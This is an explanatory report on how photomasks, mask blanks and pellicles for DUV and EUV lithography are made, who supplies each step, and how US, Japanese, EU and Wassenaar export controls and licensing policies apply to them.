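# Export controls on photomask blanks, pellicles and mask-making equipment

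## How a photomask is made and who supplies each step

A photomask, also called a mask or reticle, is a flat plate, usually of glass, that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography scanner shines light onto the mask to project the pattern at one-quarter scale onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, so each design needs its own set of masks, and a factory cannot make the chip without them. Export controls on masks require companies to get a government licence before sending certain masks, mask materials or mask-making machines to certain countries or customers. The United States, Japan and several European states have such controls, and since 2022 the United States has tightened its own, mainly against China.

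Advanced chipmaking uses two kinds of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography here means lithography with 193-nanometre (nm) light, either dry or with a film of water between the lens and the wafer (immersion). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light and entered mass production in the late 2010s. The two need very different masks, but the steps for making them follow much the same order, and the process is easier to follow for a DUV mask.

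### From glass plate to finished mask

A blank maker does the first part of the work, producing the mask blank, a polished and coated plate with no pattern on it yet. HOYA, a Japanese company, makes blanks for chips and finished masks for display panels. For its display masks, it buys glass from a materials manufacturer, polishes it, deposits films on it and adds a coat of resist, a material that changes chemically where a beam strikes it. Chip blanks go through the same stages to much tighter tolerances. For a DUV mask, the plate is quartz, which lets the light through, and the film is typically chromium, which blocks it. The blank maker also inspects the plate for pits and particles, because a flaw under the film is very hard to remove later.

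The blank then goes to a mask shop. Photronics, a large American mask maker, describes the shop's steps in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). The shop converts the customer's circuit design into pattern data, exposes the pattern on the blank, develops and etches it, and inspects the result against the design. It then repairs any defects, cleans the plate, mounts a pellicle if the customer needs one, inspects again and ships. Customers sometimes want the first masks of a set within 24 hours of handing over the design, but Photronics usually waits a year or more for certain imaging and inspection tools.

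A mask writer exposes the pattern with either a laser, which is good enough for coarser layers, or electrons, which can draw finer shapes. Older electron-beam writers have a single beam and expose the pattern shape by shape, so intricate masks take longer. A multi-beam writer has an array of 512 by 512 beams, about 262,000 in all, and switches each one on and off separately. Its writing time does not depend on how intricate the pattern is, and it can draw curves. Two companies have brought such machines to market, IMS Nanofabrication of Austria and NuFlare of Japan, according to *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a survey of the industry. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues, 2024) describes NuFlare's MBM-3000, which has been on the market since 2023 and whose individual beams are 12 nm wide. NuFlare's newer MBM-4000, for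 the chip generation that the industry calls A14, won a Japanese industry prize in June 2026, according to PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026).

After writing, a developer washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the exposed film down to the glass. Many DUV masks for fine layers are phase-shift masks, in which a layer below the chromium lets a little light through but delays it by half a wave. At the edge of a line, the delayed light cancels the stray light next to it, which makes the printed edge sharper. A mask of this kind takes two passes through a writer. In the process on Photronics' *Product-Proven Binary Masks* page, the shop patterns the chromium, etches the same pattern into the phase-shift layer with a plasma, coats the plate with resist again and returns it to the laser writer to mark out the area where the phase-shift layer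 will shift the light.

A flaw on a mask prints at every exposure, so mask shops spend heavily on finding and removing flaws. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains that a repair tool can remove excess film with a focused beam of electrons or ions. Photronics also repairs masks with atomic-force microscopes, which use a very fine tip. The shop then checks whether the repaired spot will print correctly, using a microscope that reproduces the scanner's lighting and optics and shows the image the wafer would receive. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany makes the standard instrument, and its product name, AIMS, has become the general term for such microscopes.

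The last step is mounting the pellicle, a thin membrane that a frame holds a few millimetres above the pattern. Dust that would have landed on the mask lands on the membrane instead, where it is too far out of focus to print.

### What EUV light demands

Most materials, including glass, absorb light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV mask has to reflect light rather than transmit it. Its reflecting surface is a stack of 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up to a strong one. Sugiyama, Mikami and colleagues (2006), at the Japanese glassmaker AGC (then Asahi Glass), showed the full structure of an early blank: low-expansion glass at the bottom, then the mirror, a protective ruthenium cap, and a tantalum-based absorber. The mask shop later etches the pattern into the absorber. A conductive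 film covers the back so the scanner can hold the mask in place electrostatically.

The glass is hard to make because it must be very flat and barely expand when heated. The mask absorbs some of the light and warms up, and any expansion moves the pattern out of place. Shiota, presenting HOYA's work in 2007, gave the industry's strictest limit as an expansion of 5 parts per billion per degree. Across the 142 mm square that matters, that is about 0.7 nm per degree, compared with about 70 nm for ordinary quartz glass. The same specification allows less than 30 nm between the highest and lowest points of that square. Flatness matters more for a mask that reflects light than for one that transmits it, because the EUV beam arrives at an angle of about six degrees and height errors shift the image sideways. HOYA's main glass for these masks was made by Corning, an American company.

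The mirror can also have defects inside it. Light that reflects from the top of a bump travels a path shorter by twice the bump's height, so a bump only 3.4 nm high, a quarter of the wavelength, is enough to put the light half a wave out of step and leave a mark on the wafer. Such a bump may begin as a speck on the glass underneath all 40 pairs, which is why the coating machine matters so much. Jinho Ahn of Hanyang University told TheElec, a South Korean trade publication, that no company could make EUV blanks without ion beam deposition machines from Veeco, an American firm, and that most Japanese blank makers had them. Ahn said this before the South Korean blank maker S&S Tech had installed its own, so the remark is some years old.

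EUV masks also need different inspection tools, because a tool with longer-wavelength light detects faults on the surface but can miss those in the layers below. Actinic inspection, which uses the same wavelength as the scanner, detects both. Lasertec of Japan developed a tool that does this with EUV light. KLA of the United States instead built an inspection machine with several electron beams and developed new detection methods for its existing tools. *EUV mask technologies* cites a user's finding, made in cooperation with Lasertec, that actinic images were 4.7 times better than DUV ones. The figure comes from a partner of the vendor, and the survey does not define "better", but actinic inspection would be expected to perform better based on the physics.

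EUV pellicles also absorb EUV light, which crosses them twice, on its way to and from the mask. A membrane that transmits 90% of the light in each direction leaves 81% for the wafer, and the scanner slows down accordingly. The membrane has to be extremely thin but still survive the heat. If it ruptures inside the scanner, production stops. Suppliers rate their films by the light-source power they can withstand. S&S Tech's *Investors Relations* (2026) lists a metal-based pellicle for 400 watts in pre-production and one for 600 watts in development.

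### Why one layer can need several masks

Non-EUV masks also matter for advanced chips because of multi-patterning, which means printing one chip layer in several exposures, usually with a different mask for each.

The smallest feature a scanner can print follows from Rayleigh's equation:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the width of the narrowest line, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines. A k₁ of 0.28 is demanding but possible. An immersion DUV scanner uses 193 nm light and has an NA of 1.35, so with this k₁, R = 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. The tightest pattern one exposure can give is then 40 nm lines with 40 nm gaps, repeating every 80 nm.

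Suppose a chip layer needs lines that repeat every 40 nm. The chipmaker can put the odd-numbered lines on one mask and the even-numbered lines on another. Each mask now has lines 80 nm apart, which the scanner can manage. The factory prints and etches the first set, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Lines every 20 nm would take four masks, each with every fourth line. The same arithmetic for an EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 gives R of about 11.5 nm, or lines every 23 nm, so the 40 nm layer needs a single EUV mask where DUV needs two. (Real counts vary. Chipmakers can also multiply lines by growing films on the sides of existing ones, which saves masks for the lines themselves but calls for extra masks to cut them to length.)

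Multi-patterning is expensive. *EUV mask technologies* cites a 2018 estimate that a single EUV exposure cuts the number of steps and the cost to nearly a third of those for four rounds of DUV printing and etching. But a chipmaker without EUV scanners can still use multi-patterning to reach fine dimensions if it has enough good DUV masks. The masks must also match one another to within a few nanometres, because misplacing one set of lines narrows the gap to the next. Working without EUV therefore requires more masks and better ones, along with good DUV blanks, writers and inspection tools to make them.

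Factories with EUV scanners still print their less demanding layers with DUV. HOYA's *Review of Operations* for fiscal 2025 reports that sales of DUV blanks grew, partly because chipmakers bought higher-value DUV blanks to use alongside EUV.

### Who supplies each step

*EUV mask technologies* counted 31 companies selling materials, tools or software to eight EUV mask shops in 2024, an average of only 2.4 for each step. The number of mask makers fell from around 60 in 1985 to fewer than 15 by 2004, as equipment costs rose.

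| Step | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Glass for EUV blanks | AGC; Corning | Japan; United States |
| Coating machines for EUV blanks | Veeco | United States |
| Blanks | HOYA, AGC, Shin-Etsu Chemical; S&S Tech | Japan; South Korea |
| Electron-beam writers | NuFlare, JEOL; IMS Nanofabrication | Japan; Austria |
| Laser writers | Mycronic | Sweden |
| Inspection tools | Lasertec; KLA | Japan; United States |
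| Repair and review tools | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany |
| Pellicles and pellicle equipment | Mitsui Chemicals; S&S Tech, FST | Japan; South Korea |
| Finished masks for sale | Tekscend Photomask, Dai Nippon Printing; Photronics | Japan; United States |

Japanese companies supply the widest range of steps, and their position is strongest in blanks. As of 2024, only HOYA and AGC had supplied EUV blanks for mass production. AGC said in its *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026) that customers regard it as the only blank maker that does everything in-house, from the glass to the final process, and that its blanks were in mass production for 2 nm logic chips. It reported EUV blank sales of 40 billion yen in 2024 and said that sales dipped in 2025 and were recovering. Shin-Etsu Chemical ranked itself second in the world in advanced blanks in its *Annual Report 2022* (2022).

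South Korea is the most likely source of a third EUV blank supplier. S&S Tech already sells blanks for DUV masks and opened a centre for EUV products in Yongin in October 2025, but in early 2026 it still listed full development of its EUV blanks as yet to come. South Korea is further along with EUV pellicles. TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up, Domestic EUV Pellicles Reportedly Enter U.S. Line* (2026) cites a Korean press report that Samsung gave FST a 25 billion won contract for pellicle-handling equipment at Samsung's new factory in Texas.

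European and US companies supply fewer steps, but they are hard to replace. A mask shop that wants a multi-beam writer has to buy from IMS or NuFlare, and a blank maker that wants to coat EUV mirrors will probably need Veeco. A change in mask size could let new suppliers compete for some of these steps. The industry has used 6-inch masks for decades, but in September 2026 the Dutch EUV scanner maker ASML announced that Samsung would join an effort to develop 12-inch masks for ASML's newest machines (ASML, 2026). Larger masks will need new blanks and new handling equipment.

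Export law generally starts with the country goods leave from, which is not always the company's home country. HOYA is building a new EUV blank plant in Singapore, next to its existing one, and expects to open it in fiscal 2028. Photronics has eleven factories, including three in the United States, three in Taiwan and two in China.

Those factories belong to a merchant mask shop, which sells to any customer. A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and works mainly for its owner. Captive shops had 63% of the $5.5 billion world market at the end of 2022, up from 35% in 2008. The largest merchant is Tekscend, which was called Toppan Photomask until October 2024. Envalith, a site that profiles companies, puts Tekscend's share of merchant sales at 37.8%, citing a survey by the trade association SEMI. Photronics sees work moving back towards the merchants. Wang (2026) reported in November, in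 *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, that chipmakers are sending out more of their conventional masks but keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house. This matters for export controls because a captive shop may never sell a mask across a border, but it has to buy blanks, pellicles and machines from abroad.

### Why governments control these goods

*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, defends the controls on national security grounds. The Bureau argues that certain equipment is essential for making advanced chips, which make supercomputers and advanced AI possible. It says AI in turn improves the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and has uses in electronic warfare, radar and jamming. The Bureau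 also cites weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. It does not think civilian sales to China can be kept separate from military ones, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs that line and its government can demand help from companies. The argument concerns chipmaking equipment in general, but it also applies to masks, since nobody can print an advanced chip without them. Many companies that commented on the earlier 2022 rule doubted that the United States could achieve much alone. They said customers would design American products out if foreign suppliers sold equivalent goods. The Bureau answered that the danger was too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 42 states that draws up common control lists, though it was still seeking that agreement. The companies had a point about masks, because the established makers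 of EUV blanks are Japanese and those of multi-beam writers are Japanese and Austrian.

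## From the Wassenaar list to a national export licence

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of arms and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Each member then issues export licences under its own law. The home countries of all the main suppliers of masks, mask materials and mask tools are members, but China, Taiwan and Singapore are not. Russia is also a member, and since 2022 its membership has held up new entries for chipmaking equipment.

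### How an entry becomes law

A member proposes each new entry. The Experts Group works on the lists, and the plenary of all members makes the decisions, normally every December in Vienna. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop an entry. An entry describes a product by its technical features and names no country or buyer.

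A change to the Wassenaar list affects exporters only once governments copy it into their own law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security does this by amending the Commerce Control List. To carry out the decisions of the December 2017 plenary, it revised 50 entries, including 3B001 and 3B002, which cover equipment for making and testing chips. In the European Union, the Commission replaces Annex I of the dual-use regulation, which is the control list shared by all member states. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I* says this usually happens at least once a year, and that the change takes effect only after a two-month scrutiny period. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the EU's 2025 update drew on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. It took effect on 15 November 2025, more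 than eleven months later.

Japan controls exports through three layers of law. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for certain goods, a cabinet order names the broad types, and an ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the technical details. METI can therefore extend a control by amending the ordinance alone if the cabinet order already names the type of goods.

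### What an exporter has to do

The exporter first classifies the product by comparing its specifications with the entries on the list. US and EU codes have the same structure. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. The other letters are A for systems and components, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how such as designs and manufacturing instructions. A further letter identifies the item. For example, EUV masks are 3B001.q on the US list.

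The general notes in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cover several cases that are awkward to classify. Used goods are treated the same as new ones, so a second-hand mask writer needs the same licence as a new one. An unlisted machine is also controlled if a listed component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove that component. Know-how for making a listed product is controlled too, but once a government has approved the export of a machine, the supplier may also pass on the minimum know-how the customer needs to install, run and repair it.

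The exporter then checks the destination. Each US entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Country Chart shows which reasons require a licence for which countries. Some newer entries refer to a paragraph of the regulations instead of the chart. If the product needs a licence, an exception may still allow shipment without one. The exporter also has to check the rules on end use and end users, which can require a licence even for an unlisted product.

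If no exception fits, the company applies for a licence, describing the goods, the buyer and the intended use, often with a signed statement from the end user. Officials judge the application against a review policy, which sets how much the applicant has to prove. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, as of April 2026, they consider the kind and quantity of goods, their military and civil uses, the final user, and whether the same or comparable goods are freely available abroad. If an application falls under more than one policy, the strictest applies.

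A government can relax or tighten its review policy without changing a product's technical description. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved certain AI chips for customers in China and Macau to case-by-case review.

### Russia's veto and the plenaries of 2024 and 2025

Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by Bromley and colleagues, also attributes the failure in 2025 of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. The European Commission (2025) told EU legislators that the export control regimes had adopted few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

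The members still agreed on some changes to the control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders for 3D printing. The only chipmaking item it mentions is a clarified entry on epitaxy-covered substrates, which are wafers with a crystal layer grown on top. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. It names no chipmaking equipment. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the next plenary is due in Vienna in December.

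Neither statement mentions a veto, and Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so the public record does not show which mask items Russia blocked. *Technical Proposals*, an undated document on a Latvian government website, provides some indirect evidence. It contains draft entries in Wassenaar's format and numbering, which an opening note presents as additions to what the members had already agreed. The entries include EUV masks and EUV pellicles, which both later appeared on the EU's list. This fits SIPRI's account, in which a growing number of states adopted items that members had first discussed inside Wassenaar.

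### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Other governments began adding controls under their own laws in 2023, and over the next two years the United States and its partners made those laws more alike.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
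| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 more categories of chipmaking goods |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | National regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | More equipment types, all under 3B001 and 3B002 |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Worldwide licence for EUV masks and other items; License Exception IEC |
| By 17 September 2024 | Japan | Further items, including certain electron microscopes and quantum computers |
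| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Common list extended to items blocked in Wassenaar |
| 16 December 2025 (scheduled) | United Kingdom | Similar update to the national list |

Japan and the Netherlands acted after the United States asked them for similar restrictions, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023). METI published a draft on 31 March 2023, took comments until 29 April and issued the final text on 23 May, and the rules took effect two months later. METI had to amend only the ordinance, because the cabinet order already named equipment for making and testing chips. The number of controlled categories rose from 10 to 33. Four of the new categories concern EUV masks: machines that coat the mirror, pellicles, equipment for making pellicles, and a category on mask blanks and mask testing.

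In 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put its new equipment controls in a separate entry, 3B090. Its October 2023 equipment rule moved them into 3B001 and 3B002 and added more types of equipment. A US rule of December 2024 dealt largely with end users and foreign-made goods.

The European Union had a legal difficulty that the others did not, because the Commission updates Annex I to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes. This meant that a veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement could also block an addition to the EU list. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as states that had gone ahead with their own lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A European supplier might therefore have needed a licence in one member state but not in another.

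On 23 May 2025, EU member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to which all except Cyprus belong. The Commission cited this in its regulation of 8 September as a ground for extending the EU control list. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the Commission published the text on 14 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the additions as controls that the export control regimes could not agree on unanimously but EU members endorsed.

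The new EU codes parallel those on the US list. The United States puts a 9 in the third place of the code for most items that its partners also control, and the EU uses a 5. Quantum computers are 4A906 on the US list and 4A506 on the EU list, and certain scanning electron microscopes are 3B903 and 3B503. LexBlog's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) gives the EU codes for EUV masks, 3B501.l, and EUV pellicles, 3B501.m. It also reports that the British government laid its own regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025.

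### License Exception IEC

The United States also had to work without Wassenaar, and it offered other countries an incentive to match its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to send certain goods to any country, including close allies. License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lifts that requirement for countries that have put equivalent controls on the same goods. Most other licence exceptions are unavailable for these goods.

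EUV masks are the only finished mask product in the scheme, which also covers software and technology for them. A US company needs a licence to send an EUV mask even to Canada, unless an exception applies, although Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom are exempt from the broadest of the ordinary national security requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides eligibility for the exception item by item and publishes the results in a table. Its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) records that the Bureau added Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September 2024, each for certain items. The 2 December 2024 version, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), lists 14 countries for certain dry-etching machines but only five for EUV masks: Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland,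 Norway and the Netherlands.

Japan is home to two of the three main merchant mask makers, but it was missing from the EUV mask line because the Bureau had not recognised any Japanese control on finished EUV masks as equivalent to its own. Japan did qualify for other items, including certain electron microscopes, quantum computers and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design, which is good evidence that it had added matching controls on these by September 2024. Germany qualified for the software related to EUV masks but not for the masks themselves. The EU's 2025 update should have made it easier for Germany and other member states to qualify, because all of them now have EUV masks on their control list.

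South Korea and Taiwan did not appear in the December 2024 table. South Korea belongs to Wassenaar, so it takes part in the group's consensus decisions and has undertaken to control the items members agree on. Taiwan is not a member and has given no such undertaking. Their absence from the table shows only that the Bureau had not found their controls equivalent for any item in the scheme, and they may still have had controls on these goods.

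An American company could still expect to get a licence to send an EUV mask to Taiwan or Singapore, though it would have to apply and wait. In 2024 the Bureau described a presumption of approval for a group of countries called A:1, made up mostly of Wassenaar members. Its regulations in April 2026 extend the presumption to groups A:5 and A:6, and A:6 includes Taiwan and Singapore.

The US chip industry broadly liked the arrangement. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) praised the attempt to harmonise controls with allies and called the new framework flexible. It complained mainly about unclear wording in the controls on gate-all-around transistor technology.

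### Why the United States gives two reasons

The US Bureau of Industry and Security controls EUV masks for both national security and regional stability. Items under national security controls are generally those on the Wassenaar lists, and the Bureau does not usually add regional stability controls to them. It added them in September 2024 because the relevant regime had not yet adopted the new controls. The same passage of the Bureau's rule refers exporters to the definition of "critical technologies" that the United States uses to screen foreign investment.

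The second reason for control changes little for an exporter, because both reasons carry a worldwide licence requirement and nearly the same review policy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 still requires the United States to seek the addition of these technologies to the multilateral Wassenaar list.

US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For EUV mask technology, the licence requirement applies to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China or another country of concern. Staff and contractors who already worked for a company on 6 September 2024 are exempt. An American mask shop can therefore keep its existing Chinese engineers on EUV work, but needs a licence before sharing that technology with a new one.

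### How the licensing policies compare

Under US policy towards China, EUV masks face a presumption of denial. The policy for other mask items depends on which part of the regulations covers them.

| Mask item | US entry | Where a licence is needed | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV masks | 3B001.q | Every country, unless an exception applies | Presumption of denial |
| Machines that coat EUV mirrors; EUV pellicles; equipment for making them | 3B001.k to m | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Policy of the rule on advanced chip factories where it applies; case by case if no end-use or end-user rule does |
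| EUV blanks; mask writers | 3B001.j; 3B001.f.3 | Most countries outside group A:1 | General approval for civil users and uses; presumption of denial for weapons |

Oddly, a finished EUV mask faces a presumption of denial, while the blank it is made from falls under a policy that starts from approval if the customer is civilian. This is largely because the blank entry came through Wassenaar and kept the ordinary policy for China, whereas EUV masks were added in the 2024 package, which has its own policy.

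Even under that general approval, officials have to consider whether the buyer has diverted goods before, whether US agencies can check how it uses them, and whether its government encourages the transfer of civil goods to military use. The last point matters for China because of the Bureau's view of military-civil fusion. A stricter end-use policy can apply instead if the blanks are for a factory that makes advanced chips. Officials also refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the American defence industry.

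Japan's rules do not single out China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the three main documents by a Washington think tank, notes that much press coverage speculated that China was the target but that the controls apply to every destination. What varies is the type of licence. Nakagawa and colleagues describe four groups of countries:

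- For trusted countries, including the United States, a company can use a general bulk licence, which covers many shipments without a separate application for each.
- For a second group, it needs a special general bulk licence, which requires an internal compliance programme.
- For a third group, including China, the only bulk licence available is one for repeated sales to the same customer. Other sales need individual licences.
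- For countries such as North Korea, no bulk licence is available.

Japan controls know-how for designing or making the new items more strictly than the items themselves. Even for the United States, the only bulk licence available is the one for an established partner. METI can therefore monitor the spread of manufacturing knowledge among Japan's allies more closely than product sales.

Japan's all-destination rule has an advantage over the American approach to pellicles and coating machines because it requires a licence for the first shipment, wherever the goods are going. The US requirement applies only to China and a few other countries, so officials have no licence application to examine when the goods go first to a trading company elsewhere. However, a Japanese exporter cannot tell from the published categories how likely METI is to approve a sale to China. Nakagawa and colleagues call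 METI's handling of individual and repeat-customer licences the crucial question for such sales.

The EU's common control list, Annex I, applies directly in every member state, but national authorities decide on licence applications. Carl Zeiss SMT applies in Germany, IMS in Austria and Mycronic in Sweden. EU law contains no equivalent of the US presumption of denial for China. Two authorities can therefore reach different decisions about similar customers for the same listed tool. Member states have been reluctant to give up such powers. In the related field of military exports, SIPRI reports that some resisted Commission proposals in 2025 for fear of losing national oversight.

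These differences affect how well the controls fit together. License Exception IEC depends on whether another country's technical thresholds are equivalent and substantially align with American ones. For coating machines and pellicles, an exclusion for some foreign-made goods is stricter. The other country must both list the item and apply the same review policy as the United States, which means agreeing to refuse the same sales. That is a larger commitment than matching the list, which is mostly a matter of drafting.

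### What licences record

Officials also learn from licence applications who wants to buy a listed product, in what quantity, and for what purpose. They can later compare the buyer's own account, given in an end-user statement, with what they find in an inspection. Even a refusal is useful, because it shows what a factory tried to buy and could not get from that supplier.

Some reporting requirements continue after a licence is approved. *New BIS License Type C79*, a notice to companies that file US export declarations, explains how to report shipments under licences held for chip factories in China. The factory's American agent obtains the licence, and other companies can then ship under it. Every declaration must include the code C79, the licence number and the product's control list code, so officials can link goods from many suppliers to one factory and see which listed items it has received.

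Wassenaar members also share information about refusals. They notify one another when they deny licences for listed dual-use goods to countries outside the group, so that a buyer cannot simply take the same request to the next supplier without that government knowing. A denial does not bind the others. Nor does the duty extend to items that states have added on their own, since it covers only the agreed list. A refusal to sell an EUV mask, for example, may never appear in a Wassenaar notice if the only basis for the control is a national or EU entry. (EU authorities have a separate system for consulting one another about refusals.)

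Bulk licences and exceptions leave fewer records because the exporter does not have to justify each sale in advance, and unlisted goods leave the fewest. Japan's 23 categories cover mask blanks only for EUV, so a Japanese supplier can usually ship DUV blanks to China without a licence unless a catch-all rule applies. Such a sale produces an invoice and a customs declaration, but no licence application, end-user statement for the licensing authority or denial notice.

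## Mask blanks and the equipment that coats them

The only mask blanks on the Wassenaar list are those for EUV lithography, under entry 3.B.1.j (3B001.j in American and European law). Members agreed on the entry in December 2017, and the United States added it to its own list on 24 October 2018. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), the Bureau of Industry and Security called these blanks critical materials for EUV lithography, which it linked to the most advanced chips. It expected about seven more licence applications a year, a plausible figure for a product that comes mainly from Japan.

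Other parts of blank-making are treated very differently. The table shows how the US list applies to a shipment to China, leaving aside the rules on end use and end users.

| Item | US entry | Does the list alone require a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV blank | 3B001.j | Yes |
| Machine that coats EUV mirrors | 3B001.k | Yes |
| Chromium or phase-shift blank for 193 nm | 3B991.b.2.b.1 | No |
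| Machine that coats DUV blanks | None by name | Usually not |
| Polished low-expansion plate for EUV | None by name | Unclear |
| Synthetic quartz plate | None by name; 6C004 for some very pure glass | Usually not |
| Polishing machine | None by name; 2B002 for some types | Usually not |
| Sputtering target | None by name | Usually not |

### The three conditions for an EUV blank

The entry for mask blanks in *The Commerce Control List* covers only blanks that have a multilayer reflector "consisting of molybdenum and silicon", are "specially designed" for EUV lithography, and comply with SEMI Standard P37. This wording is from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as of August 2026.

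The condition on the reflector excludes bare glass, however well polished. A plate with the required mirror qualifies whether or not it already has its absorber and resist. Plates with mirrors of other materials do not qualify. Researchers have built molybdenum-beryllium mirrors for light of about 11 nm, which the Bureau of Industry and Security counts as EUV because it falls between 5 and 124 nm. The entry would not cover a blank with such a mirror, but the blank would be useless in today's EUV scanners, which work at 13.5 nm.

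US law defines "specially designed." Broadly, a product qualifies if its development gave it the particular properties that make it fit the entry. The definition separates mask blanks from the molybdenum-silicon mirrors in solar telescopes and laboratory instruments. For a 6-inch plate being shipped to a mask shop, the term is unlikely to cause much dispute.

P37, SEMI's *Specification for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Substrates and Blanks* (2013), is an industry standard first published in 2001. Its main purpose is to ensure that plates fit the carriers, process machines and scanners they pass through, but it also covers some properties of the glass and films. Shiota's slides show two of its thermal expansion classes, with limits of 5 and 10 parts per billion per degree. *Vendor capability for low thermal expansion mask substrates for EUV lithography*, an early study of suppliers, refers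 to its flatness specification. For other properties, SEMI leaves the buyer and supplier to agree on values in the purchase order.

The standard is now "inactive" because the conditions for keeping it current have lapsed. The export control still applies, since SEMI says inactive standards remain valid for use. But the entry does not name an edition of P37, so exporters have to assume the 2013 text applies.

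### Whether a blank can escape by departing from P37

A blank is controlled only if it meets all the conditions, so a supplier could legally avoid the control by missing one of them. Changing the size or shape of the plate would gain the supplier little, because a plate that does not fit a scanner is useless to a chipmaker. Missing the limits on thermal expansion or flatness would be easier. Such a blank could still help a laboratory learn to write and etch EUV masks, even if it were not good enough for production.

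The entry sets no limit on defects, although chipmakers care about them more than almost anything else. A poor EUV blank needs a licence just as a nearly perfect one does. This is sensible for a control meant to slow down learning, and it saves officials from checking suppliers' defect counts.

A change of format could open a larger gap. EUV masks are now 6-inch squares, but *EUVL mask substrate specifications (wafer type)* (Tong, 1999) described round 200 mm masks for an early American test scanner. A blank for the 12-inch masks that ASML and Samsung are developing would probably not comply with P37, because the 2013 edition describes plates that fit the existing equipment. The finished mask would then fall outside 3B001.q as well, because that entry covers only EUV masks whose blank meets 3B001.j. Another mask entry might still apply, depending on the chip. SEMI could solve the problem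 by revising the standard, and each government could amend its own list, but amending the Wassenaar entry would need Russia's consent.

A blank that falls outside 3B001.j remains on the US list under 3B991, a low-level entry that also covers ordinary DUV blanks.

License Exception GBS lets US exporters ship even blanks that meet 3B001.j without a licence to a group of countries that includes Taiwan but not China. The exception covers many Wassenaar-type items, but not finished EUV masks.

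### How ion-beam deposition builds the mirror

Ion-beam deposition is a form of sputtering, in which fast ions hit a solid target and knock atoms off its surface. The atoms land on the plate and build up a film. An ion source in the vacuum chamber fires a beam of heavy gas ions, such as argon or xenon, at a molybdenum target until the layer is thick enough. The machine then swings a silicon target into the beam and deposits the next layer. Forty of these pairs make 80 layers, about 280 nm thick in total. The plate rotates throughout so that the film grows evenly.

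In the more common magnetron sputtering, the ionised gas sits in front of the target and fairly close to the plate. An ion-beam machine keeps the ionised gas inside the source, which allows a better vacuum around the plate. Engineers can also set the energy and angle of the beam separately.

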